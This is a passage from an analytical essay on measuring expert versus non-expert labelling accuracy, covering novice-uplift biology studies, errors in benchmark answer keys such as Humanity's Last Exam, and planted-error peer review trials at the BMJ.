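Luck could explain a fall of more than 11 points, if some questions entered the subset only because the original validators happened to answer them correctly. But the new experts were different people, perhaps with different pay, time limits or specialties, so this selection effect may not explain all of it. The 81.3% is also odd, because it would be 100% if Rein and colleagues had kept only questions that both experts answered correctly. They may have also kept some questions where experts later acknowledged their mistakes, but this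 is a guess.

OpenAI's announcement mentions new experts but no new non-experts. The original non-experts' score on Diamond is too low for the same reason that the original experts' score is too high, so new non-experts would probably score higher. Comparing OpenAI's 70% with the original non-experts' score would correct only the bias in the expert score.

A tester who needs to filter questions can avoid the problem by using different people for filtering and scoring. With two experts per question, the tester could keep the questions that the first expert got right and count only the second expert's answers. The second expert's score would then be a fair estimate of expert accuracy on questions of that kind. The non-experts who are scored also need to be different from any whose answers are used for filtering.

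### Ninety minutes of searching

In the more recent *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) let non-experts search for longer. They gave biology questions to ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film, psychology or communications. They mainly wanted to measure how much language models help such people, but in one condition the participants had only the ordinary web. Participants could spend up to 90 minutes on a question. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes and could use anything except language models and colleagues.

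On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the experts scored 22.2% and the novices with web search 5.1%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work with pathogens, the experts scored 31.0% and the novices 10.4%.

The experts' scores look poor because the marking was strict. Each question listed between 4 and 10 statements, and a person had to identify exactly which ones were true. This marking also makes the experts' lead look bigger than it would on single judgments. If every question had five statements, and a person judged each one independently with the same accuracy, the experts' score of 22.2% would correspond to being right on 74% of statements, and the non-experts' 5.1% to 55%. The fourfold lead on whole questions would then be a lead of about 19 points per statement. The same calculation for the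 pathogen test gives 79% and 64%. A preference label is a single judgment, so the per-statement figures are a better guide to it. The gaps between them are not far from the 21 points estimated for GPQA, though this may be partly coincidence, since both calculations rest on rough assumptions.

The novices' low scores are more telling because they had extra time, which should have helped them. They also recorded a best guess every 30 minutes, and Zhang and colleagues found that the scores of people without language models stayed largely the same as they worked. Another hour would probably have helped them little.

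However, factors other than training in biology explain some of the gap. These participants were less similar to the experts than GPQA's doctoral candidates were, and they earned a flat $28 an hour with no reward for correct answers. Ten people are also too few to represent non-experts in general. The study is better evidence about capable generalists whom a developer might hire than about scientists in neighboring fields.

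At $28 an hour, a novice who used the full 90 minutes would cost $42 per question. The same money would buy half an hour from an expert who charged $84 an hour. Hiring people at a lower hourly rate therefore doesn't always make hard questions cheaper to answer, even before counting the difference in accuracy.

A developer also could not easily make the novices' labels reliable by keeping only the confident ones. Across the study's tests, people without language models who reported 100% confidence were right only about 35% of the time.

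### When search results contain AI-written answers

In 2023, web search mostly returned pages that people had written. Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results, and anyone with web access can also use a chatbot. LabIndex lists Diamond scores of 93% to 94% for the best models in June 2026, so a non-expert who pasted a Diamond question into one of them would usually get the right answer. Repeating the GPQA comparison with unrestricted web access would therefore mostly test whether the non-experts thought to ask a chatbot.

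Zhang and colleagues' results show how much this matters. Their participants answered some questions with the web alone and others with both the web and several language models:

| | Experts, no language models | Novices, web only | Novices, web and language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.2% | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.0% | 10.4% | 41.3% |

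Experts outscored novices who had only the web by 17 points on the first test and 21 on the second. They scored 6 and 10 points lower than novices who had language models. On a third test, of molecular biology techniques, experts still outscored the novices with language models, 32.5% to 25.3%.

The experts had no language models, so the negative figures reflect a difference in tools as well as training, and they don't show that training in virology has become worthless for labeling. To isolate the effect of training, the tester would need a group of experts with the same models. Those experts might gain less from the models because they already know more, or gain more because they can tell when a model is wrong. Of the novices with language models, 83% tried to verify an output at least once. But Zhang and colleagues found that greater deference to the models was associated with better scores,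 which suggests that the novices' own judgment often made the answers worse.

A study of ordinary search has to keep these tools out. Zhang and colleagues told participants in the web-only condition to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary, and logged every use of the language models on their own platform. They could not rule out that someone used a chatbot elsewhere, but they argue that participants had little reason to, since most were hourly staff working in person without performance bonuses.

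Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, went much further. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The trial had no expert group, but its treatment of search is a useful model for tests that do:

- The participants used laptops and phones that the study provided, and only during supervised sessions.
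- Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked chatbots and AI summaries for the internet-only group.
- Participants could read discussion forums but not post, and email and messaging apps were off limits, so nobody could ask an expert for help.
- The study recorded search histories and asked about AI use in an exit survey.

Even with these controls, 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only group reported occasional use of AI tools. Excluding them did not change any of the study's conclusions. The rate would probably be higher in a less careful study, and researchers would need to ask participants about AI use to find out.

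A firewall can block a chatbot, but it can't block every article or forum post written with one. A tester could restrict raters to an archived copy of the web from before such text became common, but this would also exclude newer research. Saving every page that raters open is less restrictive and lets the tester check later where a wrong answer came from.

AI-written search results could also be a new source of shared mistakes among raters. If three non-experts read the same faulty summary at the top of their search results, a majority vote probably won't correct the error, and an expert who reads the summary may make it too.

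Searching also creates a problem for known-answer items because the answers may be online. A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two public tests, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, posted in full. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. For LAB-Bench, participants could find few of the questions, and the researchers asked them not to look at the answers. New, unpublished questions are safer for any test that allows searching.

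### What search and tools add to preference labels

The studies above ask people to answer questions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on preference labels, although it measures their accuracy only indirectly. The experiment tested which parts of the annotation procedure helped in building a family of reward models. The same annotators labelled three different sets of pairs under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. In the second, they also saw a language model's notes on each pair, which covered the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. In the third, they followed the full protocol, which added search engines and language models as tools.

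Liu and colleagues then trained a reward model on each set of labels and compared each model's average benchmark score with the starting model's.

| Labels added | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With notes on each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| With notes, search and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the experiment, the researchers checked that the three sets of pairs were about equally useful for training, and found differences of up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from plain labels is smaller than that, so it may only reflect a difference between sets. The additional 2.1 points from the full protocol are more than three times the 0.6-point difference, and so are harder to explain this way.

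The experiment does not show how much of those 2.1 points came from search. The protocol required annotators to use a search engine whenever a pair needed fact-checking, but it also had them instruct a language model to run code and check whether it worked, and let them consult chatbots and specialised models for mathematics. The experiment also did not compare experts with non-experts, so it does not show whether tools narrow the gap between them.

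The annotators were probably not just copying a language model's judgments. The protocol prohibited them from relying fully on models, and in a related experiment Liu and colleagues found that having language models filter the data on their own raised the score by only 0.1. People with tools seem to have contributed something that those models alone did not. Those models were older and weaker than today's, though, so this may no longer be true.

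The larger uncertainty is how a reward model's score relates to the accuracy of the labels it was trained on. Better labels normally produce a better reward model, but the score also depends on how well the labelled pairs match the benchmarks. Some benchmarks measure general human preferences as well as correctness. A gain of 3.2 points could therefore come from a small improvement in label accuracy or a large one. Liu and colleagues could have measured label accuracy directly by mixing pairs with known answers into each set and counting how many the annotators labelled correctly.

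### Which questions search equalises

Search should help most when the answer is written plainly on a reliable page and the question contains the words needed to find it. In the painkiller pair from earlier, a layperson can look up the maximum daily dose in a minute, and then the pharmacist has no advantage in deciding which answer states it correctly. The same goes for dates, definitions, the text of a statute and the arguments that a common programming function accepts.

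GPQA's questions are the opposite case, but people disagree about why searching fails on them. Vals AI describes them as requiring deep understanding and reasoning rather than recall or search. From the New World argues that they mainly test a kind of information retrieval that search engines cannot yet perform. If non-experts fail because they can't find the relevant facts, a developer could give them the right documents instead of paying experts. The documents won't help if non-experts fail because they can't reason with the facts.

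One result from Zhang and colleagues gives the first view some support. On a long virology task, they gave participants the key scientific paper at the start. People without language models scored 58% and people with them scored 53%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Language models had helped on all seven of the study's other tests, and the researchers suggest that providing the paper changed this task from searching to reading. However, the participants on this task had scientific and programming backgrounds, and there was no expert group, so specialists might still have done much better with the same paper.

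Search can also teach practical skills. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 55% of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells in culture well enough to pass the test, although the researchers had expected this to be hard without a mentor. Participants rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But only 6.6% of the group completed the trial's core sequence of three laboratory tasks, which required them to choose the right materials and carry out several procedures correctly. A single technique that many people have demonstrated on video seems much easier to learn than the judgment needed to plan the work.

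Together with the GPQA result, this suggests that search does little to help non-experts match experts when they have to combine several facts, adapt a standard method to unusual circumstances or work out why something failed. Search may also fail when the rater doesn't know the technical name for the problem, or when a popular misconception fills the first page of results. None of these studies varied the type of question while holding everything else constant, so the distinction between questions where search helps and those where it doesn't is partly inferred. The studies also come from the natural sciences. Anyone can look up plenty of facts in law and medicine, but deciding which rule or guideline applies to a particular client or patient looks more like the questions on which search failed.

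A developer's preference data will usually contain some pairs that anyone can look up and some that they can't. Suppose experts beat non-experts with web search by 2 points on the first kind, which makes up 80% of the data, and by 20 points on the second. The overall expert advantage is then 5.6 points, which may seem too small to justify the cost. But if the developer can identify the harder pairs in advance and send only those to experts, it keeps 4 of the 5.6 points with a fifth as many expert labels.

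## When the answer key is wrong

In science, medicine and law, the people who write and approve an answer key are usually experts in the same field as the test-takers. If most of the profession holds a mistaken belief, the question's author puts it in the key and a reviewer approves it. Experts then gain a point for repeating the mistake, and a non-expert who answers correctly loses one.

In 1980, most doctors thought that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. An exam from that year would have marked "a bacterial infection" as wrong, although infection later turned out to be a major cause. Asking more gastroenterologists to check the key would have made it look more reliable without correcting the error.

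Keys also contain slips that other experts don't make. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) corrected the key to a test about long documents. One answer gave the change in Amazon's allowance for returned goods as 60.3%, but the allowance had fallen from 156 to 62, so the correct figure was −60.3%. Under the old key, anyone who calculated the change correctly scored nothing on that question.

Careless errors in an answer key make the expert advantage look smaller than it is, but errors that reflect mistaken beliefs common among experts can make it look much larger. A tester therefore needs to know why the wrong answers are in the key as well as how many there are.

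### How wrong keys change the measured advantage

Suppose each item has two options, and the key names the wrong one on a share e of items, regardless of what the raters believe. A rater with true accuracy a matches the key either by being right where the key is right or by being wrong where the key is wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

The first e is the same for every rater, so it disappears when the tester subtracts one group's score from another's:

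measured advantage = true advantage × (1 − 2e)

If 10% of the keys are wrong, experts who are right 80% of the time score 74%, and non-experts who are right 60% of the time score 58%, so a 20-point advantage looks like 16 points. The smaller gap is also harder to detect. In the earlier calculation, telling 80% from 70% took about 290 judgments per group. With 10% of the keys wrong, the tester has to tell 74% from 66%, which takes about 510.

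Wrong keys do less damage when there are more options, because a rater who is wrong is less likely to pick the same wrong answer as the key. With four options and evenly spread mistakes, the factor is 1 − 4e/3, and with free-text answers it is close to 1 − e. An error rate that is tolerable in an exam can therefore do more harm in preference pairs made from that exam, at least where the pair's "incorrect" answer is really the correct one.

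Suppose 20% of the keys are wrong and the experts believe all of these wrong answers. The experts are right on 90% of the other items, and the non-experts are right on 60% of all items.

| | Experts | Non-experts | Expert advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 72% | 60% | 12 points |
| Answers that match the key | 92% | 56% | 36 points |

The test triples the experts' advantage. If 40% of the keys were wrong in this way, the experts would really be 6 points less accurate than the non-experts, but the test would put them 42 points ahead. The tester couldn't detect the error from the scores, because experts who were right 92% of the time would get the same result with a perfect key.

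Non-experts who use web search to find and copy the profession's standard view also gain credit for its mistakes. This makes both groups look too accurate and reduces experts' false advantage. Since a real key can contain both slips and shared mistakes, GPQA's 31-point gap could be too small or too large.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,500 very hard questions for testing language models, written by nearly 1,000 academics and other specialists. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest have short exact answers. Reviewers with graduate degrees approved the questions but didn't have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, so their approval was better evidence that a question was well formed than that its answer was right.

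In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It combined human review with AI analysis and found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked which noble gas made up the smallest share of Earth's matter in 2002. The answer key listed oganesson, but only five atoms of it have ever existed, and it may not be a gas.

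Phan and colleagues then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Several experts examined each question, and the question's writer could reply to objections. The experts disagreed on about 18% of the questions, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. For the whole exam, Phan and colleagues report 15.4% disagreement, a figure they reached by auditing 300 questions, removing or revising others with similar faults, and auditing a new sample of 300.

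*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough audit. Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several language models then tried the question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 uncertain.

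| Audit | Questions | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research directly contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts still disagree after the author's reply | 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | One expert disagrees | 25% |
| Phan and colleagues | All subjects, after a first round of repairs | Experts still disagree after the author's reply | 15.4% |
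| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects | Auditors could not approve the question and answer as they stood | 73% |

The 73% is not an error rate, because a question could fail without anyone finding a mistake in it. Zhai and colleagues required positive evidence that a question was sound. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and treated questions as uncertain if they came from fields that are harder to verify. Many revisions fixed notation or the worked solution without changing the answer.

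Their model scores allow a rough estimate of how many questions had their wording or answer changed. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose by 38 points on the changed text-only questions and by 10 points on the full text-only set. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions were about 26% of the set, and most of the other models' scores give nearly the same figure. Some of these changes only clarified the wording, so the share of questions with wrong answers is lower. The uncertain questions presumably include more wrong answers.

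The difference between 18% and 25% comes from a counting rule. An invented example shows how much such a rule can matter. Suppose 15% of keys are wrong and three reviewers independently check every key. Each reviewer catches half of the wrong keys and mistakenly rejects 5% of the sound ones. The audit gives an error rate of 25% if one objection is enough to count a key as wrong, and 8% if two are needed. Someone who had only the audit results could not tell which figure was closer to the true rate.

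Letting a question's author reply to reviewers also affects the result. Phan and colleagues say that a reviewer sometimes knew of a crucial source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. Some questions rest on the author's own experiments, which a literature search may not be able to confirm. These are good reasons to hear from the author before rejecting a key. But an author who is wrong can also be persuasive, especially when nobody else has done the experiment.

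All of the auditors had a stake in the results. Phan and colleagues were defending their own test, FutureHouse released a vetted subset of its own, and Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those they tested. The revisions did not obviously favour Qwen, though. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained about 8 points on the full set, while the other models gained about 8 to 12.

It seems reasonable to assume that about a fifth of the original chemistry and biology keys were wrong or seriously disputed. In a test made of pairs, independent errors in 18% of the keys would shrink a 20-point expert advantage to about 13 points.

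The usual defect in medicine and biology questions was a plainly wrong answer. Zhai and colleagues judged 38% of the answers wrong and 59% valid among the biology and medicine questions that failed their first stage. One question described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network running through the brainstem, but the auditors changed the answer to the midbrain, which contains that nerve's nucleus. A physician who answered correctly would have been marked wrong under the old key.

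All of these audits are better at finding slips than shared mistakes. The auditors had read the same textbooks and journals as the authors, and the language models had learned from those texts too. An answer that the whole field wrongly accepts would probably pass every audit.

### Why hard tests collect wrong keys

Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question only if leading models failed it. The exception was that one model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since it might have guessed. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. If the answer key was wrong, a model that answered correctly would appear to fail, so a contributor's mistake could make an easy question look hard.

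Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys, and models solve 90% of the rest. If models never match a wrong key, they appear to fail all of that 5%, and they also fail the 9.5% of submitted questions that have correct keys but are too hard for them. A tester who keeps only the questions models appear to fail would keep 14.5% of submissions, and about 34% of those would have wrong keys.

| Sound questions that models solve | Wrong keys among the questions kept |
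|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 84% |

As models improve, a larger share of the questions that stump them have wrong answer keys, because the models answer more of the sound questions correctly. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question, of which about 13,000 stumped the models. If 5% of the attempts had wrong keys and all of those stumped the models, 27% of the 13,000 would have had wrong keys before expert review. This estimate is rough because question writers could try several versions of the same question.

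Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Two teams had independently relabelled its 50,000 validation images by hand, so Guo could filter the images and count the wrong labels among those that remained. According to one relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 61% among the 1,892 images for which all 66 image classifiers disagreed with the original label, excluding a few images the relabellers were unsure about.

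Guo's formula applies equally to written questions:

wrong keys after filtering = π × c / f

Here π is the share of wrong keys before filtering, c is the share of those that survive, and f is the share of all items that survive. In the example with 5% wrong keys, the share of surviving items with wrong keys is 5% × 1 / 14.5%, or about 34%. On ImageNet, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of roughly 1.4 each time the share of surviving images halved.

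Filtering does not always leave a test with a bad answer key. ImageNet-A was built from photographs that a classifier misidentified, from which people then selected clear pictures of a single object. An annotator working for Guo found wrong labels on 10% of the images they could judge, about the same as in ordinary ImageNet. When Guo reran the filter on ImageNet images without the human selection, 24% of the images it kept had wrong labels, compared with 6.5% of all images in the same categories. Careful human selection probably helped. However, the annotator could not decide on 60 of the 200 sampled images, so the true share of wrong labels could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

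If testers keep only the questions that models get wrong, the answer-key errors that remain are mostly ones the models don't share. Language models often repeat popular misconceptions. When the key contains the same misconception, the models appear to be right and the tester discards the question. The remaining wrong keys are therefore more likely to be slips, which shrink the expert advantage.

Filtering by expert agreement, as for GPQA's Diamond subset, has the opposite effect. Suppose 2% of keys repeat a mistake that every expert believes, and each expert is right on 65% of the remaining questions. Keeping only the questions on which two experts both match the key retains all the shared mistakes but only 42% of the other questions, so shared mistakes rise from 2% to 4.6% of the key. The filter also removes nearly all the accidental errors, which makes the key look cleaner even though it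 is now more biased in the experts' favour.

Wrong keys also penalise the best test-takers most. Zhang points out that a weak system loses little from a wrong key, because it would probably have missed the question anyway. If answers are free text and 10% of the keys are wrong, a rater who is right 40% of the time loses about 4 percentage points, while one who is right 95% of the time loses about 9.5.

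A bad answer key can reverse the ranking of two models. On the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues revised, Google's Gemini 3 Pro originally scored 19% and GPT-5.2 scored 14%. After the revisions, Gemini scored 49% and GPT-5.2 scored 52%. Gemini stayed ahead on the full set of questions.

### Ways to check a key

The surest way to avoid this circularity is to settle the answer without relying on expert opinion. Zhai and colleagues describe a mathematics question whose answer key gave a general formula that failed when they worked through small cases. The correct formula was n(n + 1)/2. A program can repeat such a calculation, run code, or check each step of a formal proof, and its result doesn't depend on what mathematicians believe.

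People still have to decide what the program should check. One exam question was about speculative decoding, in which a small language model proposes words and a larger one accepts or rejects them. The task was to give the acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The answer in the original key was below 100%, because the computer uses different routines for the two jobs and they round numbers slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, but running the program on real hardware might well have confirmed the old key. Likewise, a proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem matches the question.

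Where no such check exists, a second expert can solve the question without seeing the key. This catches most slips, because two people who work independently rarely make the same one. It takes longer than asking the expert whether the given answer looks right, but it removes the temptation to defer to the key. Independent solving doesn't catch a mistaken belief that both experts learned in training, and hiring more experts of the same kind doesn't help. An expert from a neighbouring field, or one who uses a different method, is more likely to notice the error.

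If the second expert disagrees with the key, a third person can judge the two answers without knowing which came from the key or who wrote them. Blind adjudication would have been harder to arrange for Humanity's Last Exam than an open reply from the question's author, but the author could still have submitted papers and calculations to the adjudicator. Blinding protects against deference to a famous name. It doesn't protect against the profession's shared beliefs unless the adjudicator has to decide on evidence, such as a measurement, and may overrule the textbook.

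Language models are convenient for checking an answer key, but they are trained on the same textbooks that experts learn from, so they may repeat the same mistakes. Guo found that two models together caught 68% of the wrong labels in one filtered set of images, 40% in another, and only 7% in ImageNet-A. Using models to correct a key also weakens later comparisons based on it. In the work by Zhai and colleagues, experts made the decisions but models suggested the corrections, so the higher model scores afterwards are not fully independent evidence that the corrections were right.

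An auditor's own mistakes can be measured and partly removed. The auditor checks some keys whose status is already known, which gives a detection rate and a false alarm rate. Then:

true share of wrong keys = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If an auditor catches 60% of wrong answer keys, rejects 5% of sound ones and flags 18% of a test's keys overall, about 24% of the keys are probably wrong. Guo made a similar correction for the images in ImageNet-Hard that came from outside ImageNet. In a control set, the annotator had caught 10 of 14 wrong labels and raised no false alarms. The annotator judged 41% of these images' labels wrong, and dividing that by 10/14 gives 57%. Because the control set had only 14 wrong labels, the plausible range was 40% to 90%.

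This correction depends on the quality of the control set. If experts decided which control keys were wrong, any mistake they all share also affects the controls, and the formula will not reveal it. Planted errors partly avoid this problem because the tester made them.

The choice of which keys to audit matters as much as the method. Zhang corrected 106 of 1,082 entries after looking at questions that a system had answered confidently but that were marked wrong. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but Zhang notes that it leaves the overall error rate unknown. It also misses errors that gave the system undeserved points, because it checks only answers that were marked wrong.

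In the earlier example with 20% wrong keys, the experts matched every wrong key, so rechecking only the items they missed would find no errors. A random sample of 100 items would contain about 20 wrong keys, and a check that didn't rely on the profession's opinion could find them. Random samples also need to be fairly large. With 300 questions, as in the audits by Phan and colleagues, an estimate of 15.4% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, even if every reviewer's judgment is correct.

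The expert advantage depends only on the pairs on which experts and non-experts disagree, so the tester can recheck just those. In the same example, an expert and a non-expert disagree on about 46% of pairs if the groups' mistakes on the sound items are unrelated. With an independent check, the tester would find the expert right on 28.8% of all pairs and the non-expert right on 16.8%. The difference is the true 12-point advantage, which the original key had inflated to 36 points.

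## Planted errors in scientific papers

Since the 1990s, medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in papers. In peer review, a journal's editor usually asks a few researchers to read a paper before publication, point out its faults and recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. This is much like expert preference labelling, because in both cases a trained person reads a technical text and reduces it to a verdict.

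### Building the test

The tester starts with a paper that has as few faults of its own as possible, which publication doesn't guarantee. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, studied a published heart-failure paper that had survived peer review and a later statistical re-review. They already knew of 37 places where two of its statements or results could not both be true. If a tester planted errors in a paper like that, a reviewer's complaint about anything else might be a false alarm or might identify an original flaw.

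A paper that a journal has accepted but not yet printed is a good choice for planting errors because reviewers can't look it up. The largest trial of this kind used published papers with new titles, and some reviewers traced the originals. Some of these reviewers assumed the papers must be good, while others realised the papers had been corrupted and looked harder.

The planted errors should differ in severity. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance so that the groups start out alike. If doctors can influence who gets the new treatment, the result may be worthless, whereas a wrong figure for the patients' average age might change nothing. A reviewer who finds only the first error has done better than one who finds only the second, so comparing reviewers by the number of errors they find can mislead.

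Someone other than the tester should confirm that each error is really an error. Cole and colleagues first counted table entries as discrepancies if they lacked the asterisk for a statistically significant change. Their study's peer reviewers agreed that these were serious problems but pointed out that most didn't fit the definition of a discrepancy participants were using, so Cole and colleagues dropped those entries from the count. Planted errors need the same scrutiny, since an unusual statistical method may be defensible and an expert may be right to accept it.

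Other reviewers should receive the paper without the planted errors, to measure the false alarm rate and how often reviewers reject sound work. No reviewer should know which version they have. Reviewers still have to consent, but they could agree in advance to receive an occasional test paper without being told which one it is.

Before reading any reviews, the tester decides what counts as finding an error. For example, if the planted error is biased randomisation, a reviewer who writes that "the allocation procedure is unclear" has arguably found part of it. At least two people should score the reviews without knowing who wrote them.

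### The BMJ trials

In an early test at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ), Godlee and two colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Smith (1997), the journal's editor, adds in his editorial *Peer review* that nobody found more than five and 16% found none. If all the reviewers had been equally likely to notice any given weakness, at most about 10% would have found none, so some were probably much less thorough than others.

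Godlee mainly tested whether anonymity affects reviewing. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed how many weaknesses they found. One of the five groups didn't know it was in a study, and its results didn't differ significantly from the others' either. With about 44 reports per group, the study could have detected only a large difference.

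The larger trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), tested the effect of training reviewers. The researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials, and randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to three groups. After everyone had reviewed the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and the third got no training. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

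Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Part of this rise is due to dropout, because reviewers who left the trial after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who continued (2.11 against 2.67).

| Training | Major errors found, paper 2 | Major errors found, paper 3 | Recommended rejecting paper 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
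| None | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Self-teaching package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |
| One-day workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |

Trained reviewers found about one more error than untrained reviewers on the second paper. On the third, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment for reviewers' starting scores. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection. Haste doesn't seem to explain the low counts, since reviewers in the BMJ trial spent nearly two hours on a paper with or without training, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis.

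Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed the individual errors from the same trial in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. In each of the three papers, biased randomisation was the error reviewers found most often. They were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context. Courses on clinical trials routinely cover biased randomisation, whereas noticing a problem of context may require knowledge of earlier research.

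### Did the reviewers really miss most of the errors?

*Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, cites the BMJ results as strong evidence that reviewers routinely fail to detect significant errors. But the counts include only the errors that reviewers wrote down, and a reviewer who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to keep listing others.

At least one participant did stop early. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, described doing a review whose details match Godlee's experiment. She had listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. They never asked for one. She would have scored at most three out of eight, though she had already told the editors what they needed to know.

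Greenhalgh is sure that many reviewers would have stopped listing errors once they found a fatal flaw, and Schroter and colleagues accept that some may have. But reviewers who didn't recommend rejection listed fewer errors than those who did. For example, less than 40% of them identified the biased randomisation, compared with more than 60% of those who recommended rejection. If early stopping explained most of the missed errors, the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection should have listed more, since they had no fatal flaw to stop at. They probably didn't notice the errors they left out.

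The comparison is less informative about the reviewers who recommended rejection. Noticing more errors makes a reviewer more likely to reject a paper, so these reviewers would have listed more errors even if many of them stopped early. Their true detection rate could be well above 30%. A tester could find out by asking reviewers for a complete list of errors after they submit a verdict.

The reviewers missed most of the errors in their written reports, but they did much better at recommending the right verdict. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the right recommendation for all three papers, and about three quarters of the untrained reviewers recommended it for the second and third.

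Even that success is hard to interpret, because nobody reviewed a sound version of the papers. Suppose 76% of reviewers reject the corrupted paper. If 20% would also have rejected the original, they can clearly tell the two apart, but if 70% would have, a rejection is very weak evidence that a paper contains the errors. The effect of training is ambiguous for the same reason, since the trained reviewers may have become better at spotting errors or just more willing to criticise.

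### What the trials leave out about expert advantage

The BMJ trials also had no non-expert group, so they can't show whether training helped the reviewers find errors. A detection rate of 30% would be impressive if scientists from other fields found 5% of the errors, but disappointing if they also found 30%. Schroter and colleagues chose papers about medical records and communication, which reviewers from any area of health care could judge. Their trial therefore tested knowledge of research methods more than of a specialty, and an economist who runs randomised trials might have done as well.

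Cole and colleagues came closer to an expert comparison, though with errors that had not been planted. They asked 260 people to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of the heart-failure paper. Half were medical students, and most of the others ranged from research students and junior doctors to professors. Together they found two discrepancies that the researchers had missed, bringing the total to 39. The average participant found less than 5% of these, and 62% of participants found none. Participants who weren't students found significantly more than the students did, but the median in both groups was zero.

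Experience helped only a little. The correlation between the number of discrepancies found and the number of papers a participant had published was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for time spent on the task. This is plausible because finding the discrepancies took arithmetic and patience, and a cardiologist has no obvious advantage in either. One discrepancy was a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient accounts for 0.5%. Another was a fall from 1,546 to 1,539 that the paper reported as −29.3 instead of −7. The result is good evidence that expertise adds little to that kind of checking, but almost no evidence about whether it helps people spot a biased randomisation.

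Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017), in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, gave neurology trainees papers with ten planted errors each. The study might have supplied the missing comparison group, but they scored the general quality of the reviews instead of counting the errors found. The trainees averaged about 3.5 out of 5 on the first paper, while the BMJ reviewers averaged 2.7 on a version of the same scale. These scores don't show that the trainees were better reviewers, because the two studies used different papers and scorers.

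Another comparison tested COBPeer, an online tool based on a standard checklist for reporting trials. After completing a training module, 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a trial report each used the tool to assess one. Two experienced reviewers supplied the reference answers. The researchers caught 86% of the inadequately reported checklist items, while the journals' usual peer review caught 20%. The researchers also wrongly flagged 39% of the adequately reported items, against 23% for usual peer review. Usual peer review therefore flagged adequately and inadequately reported items at similar rates.

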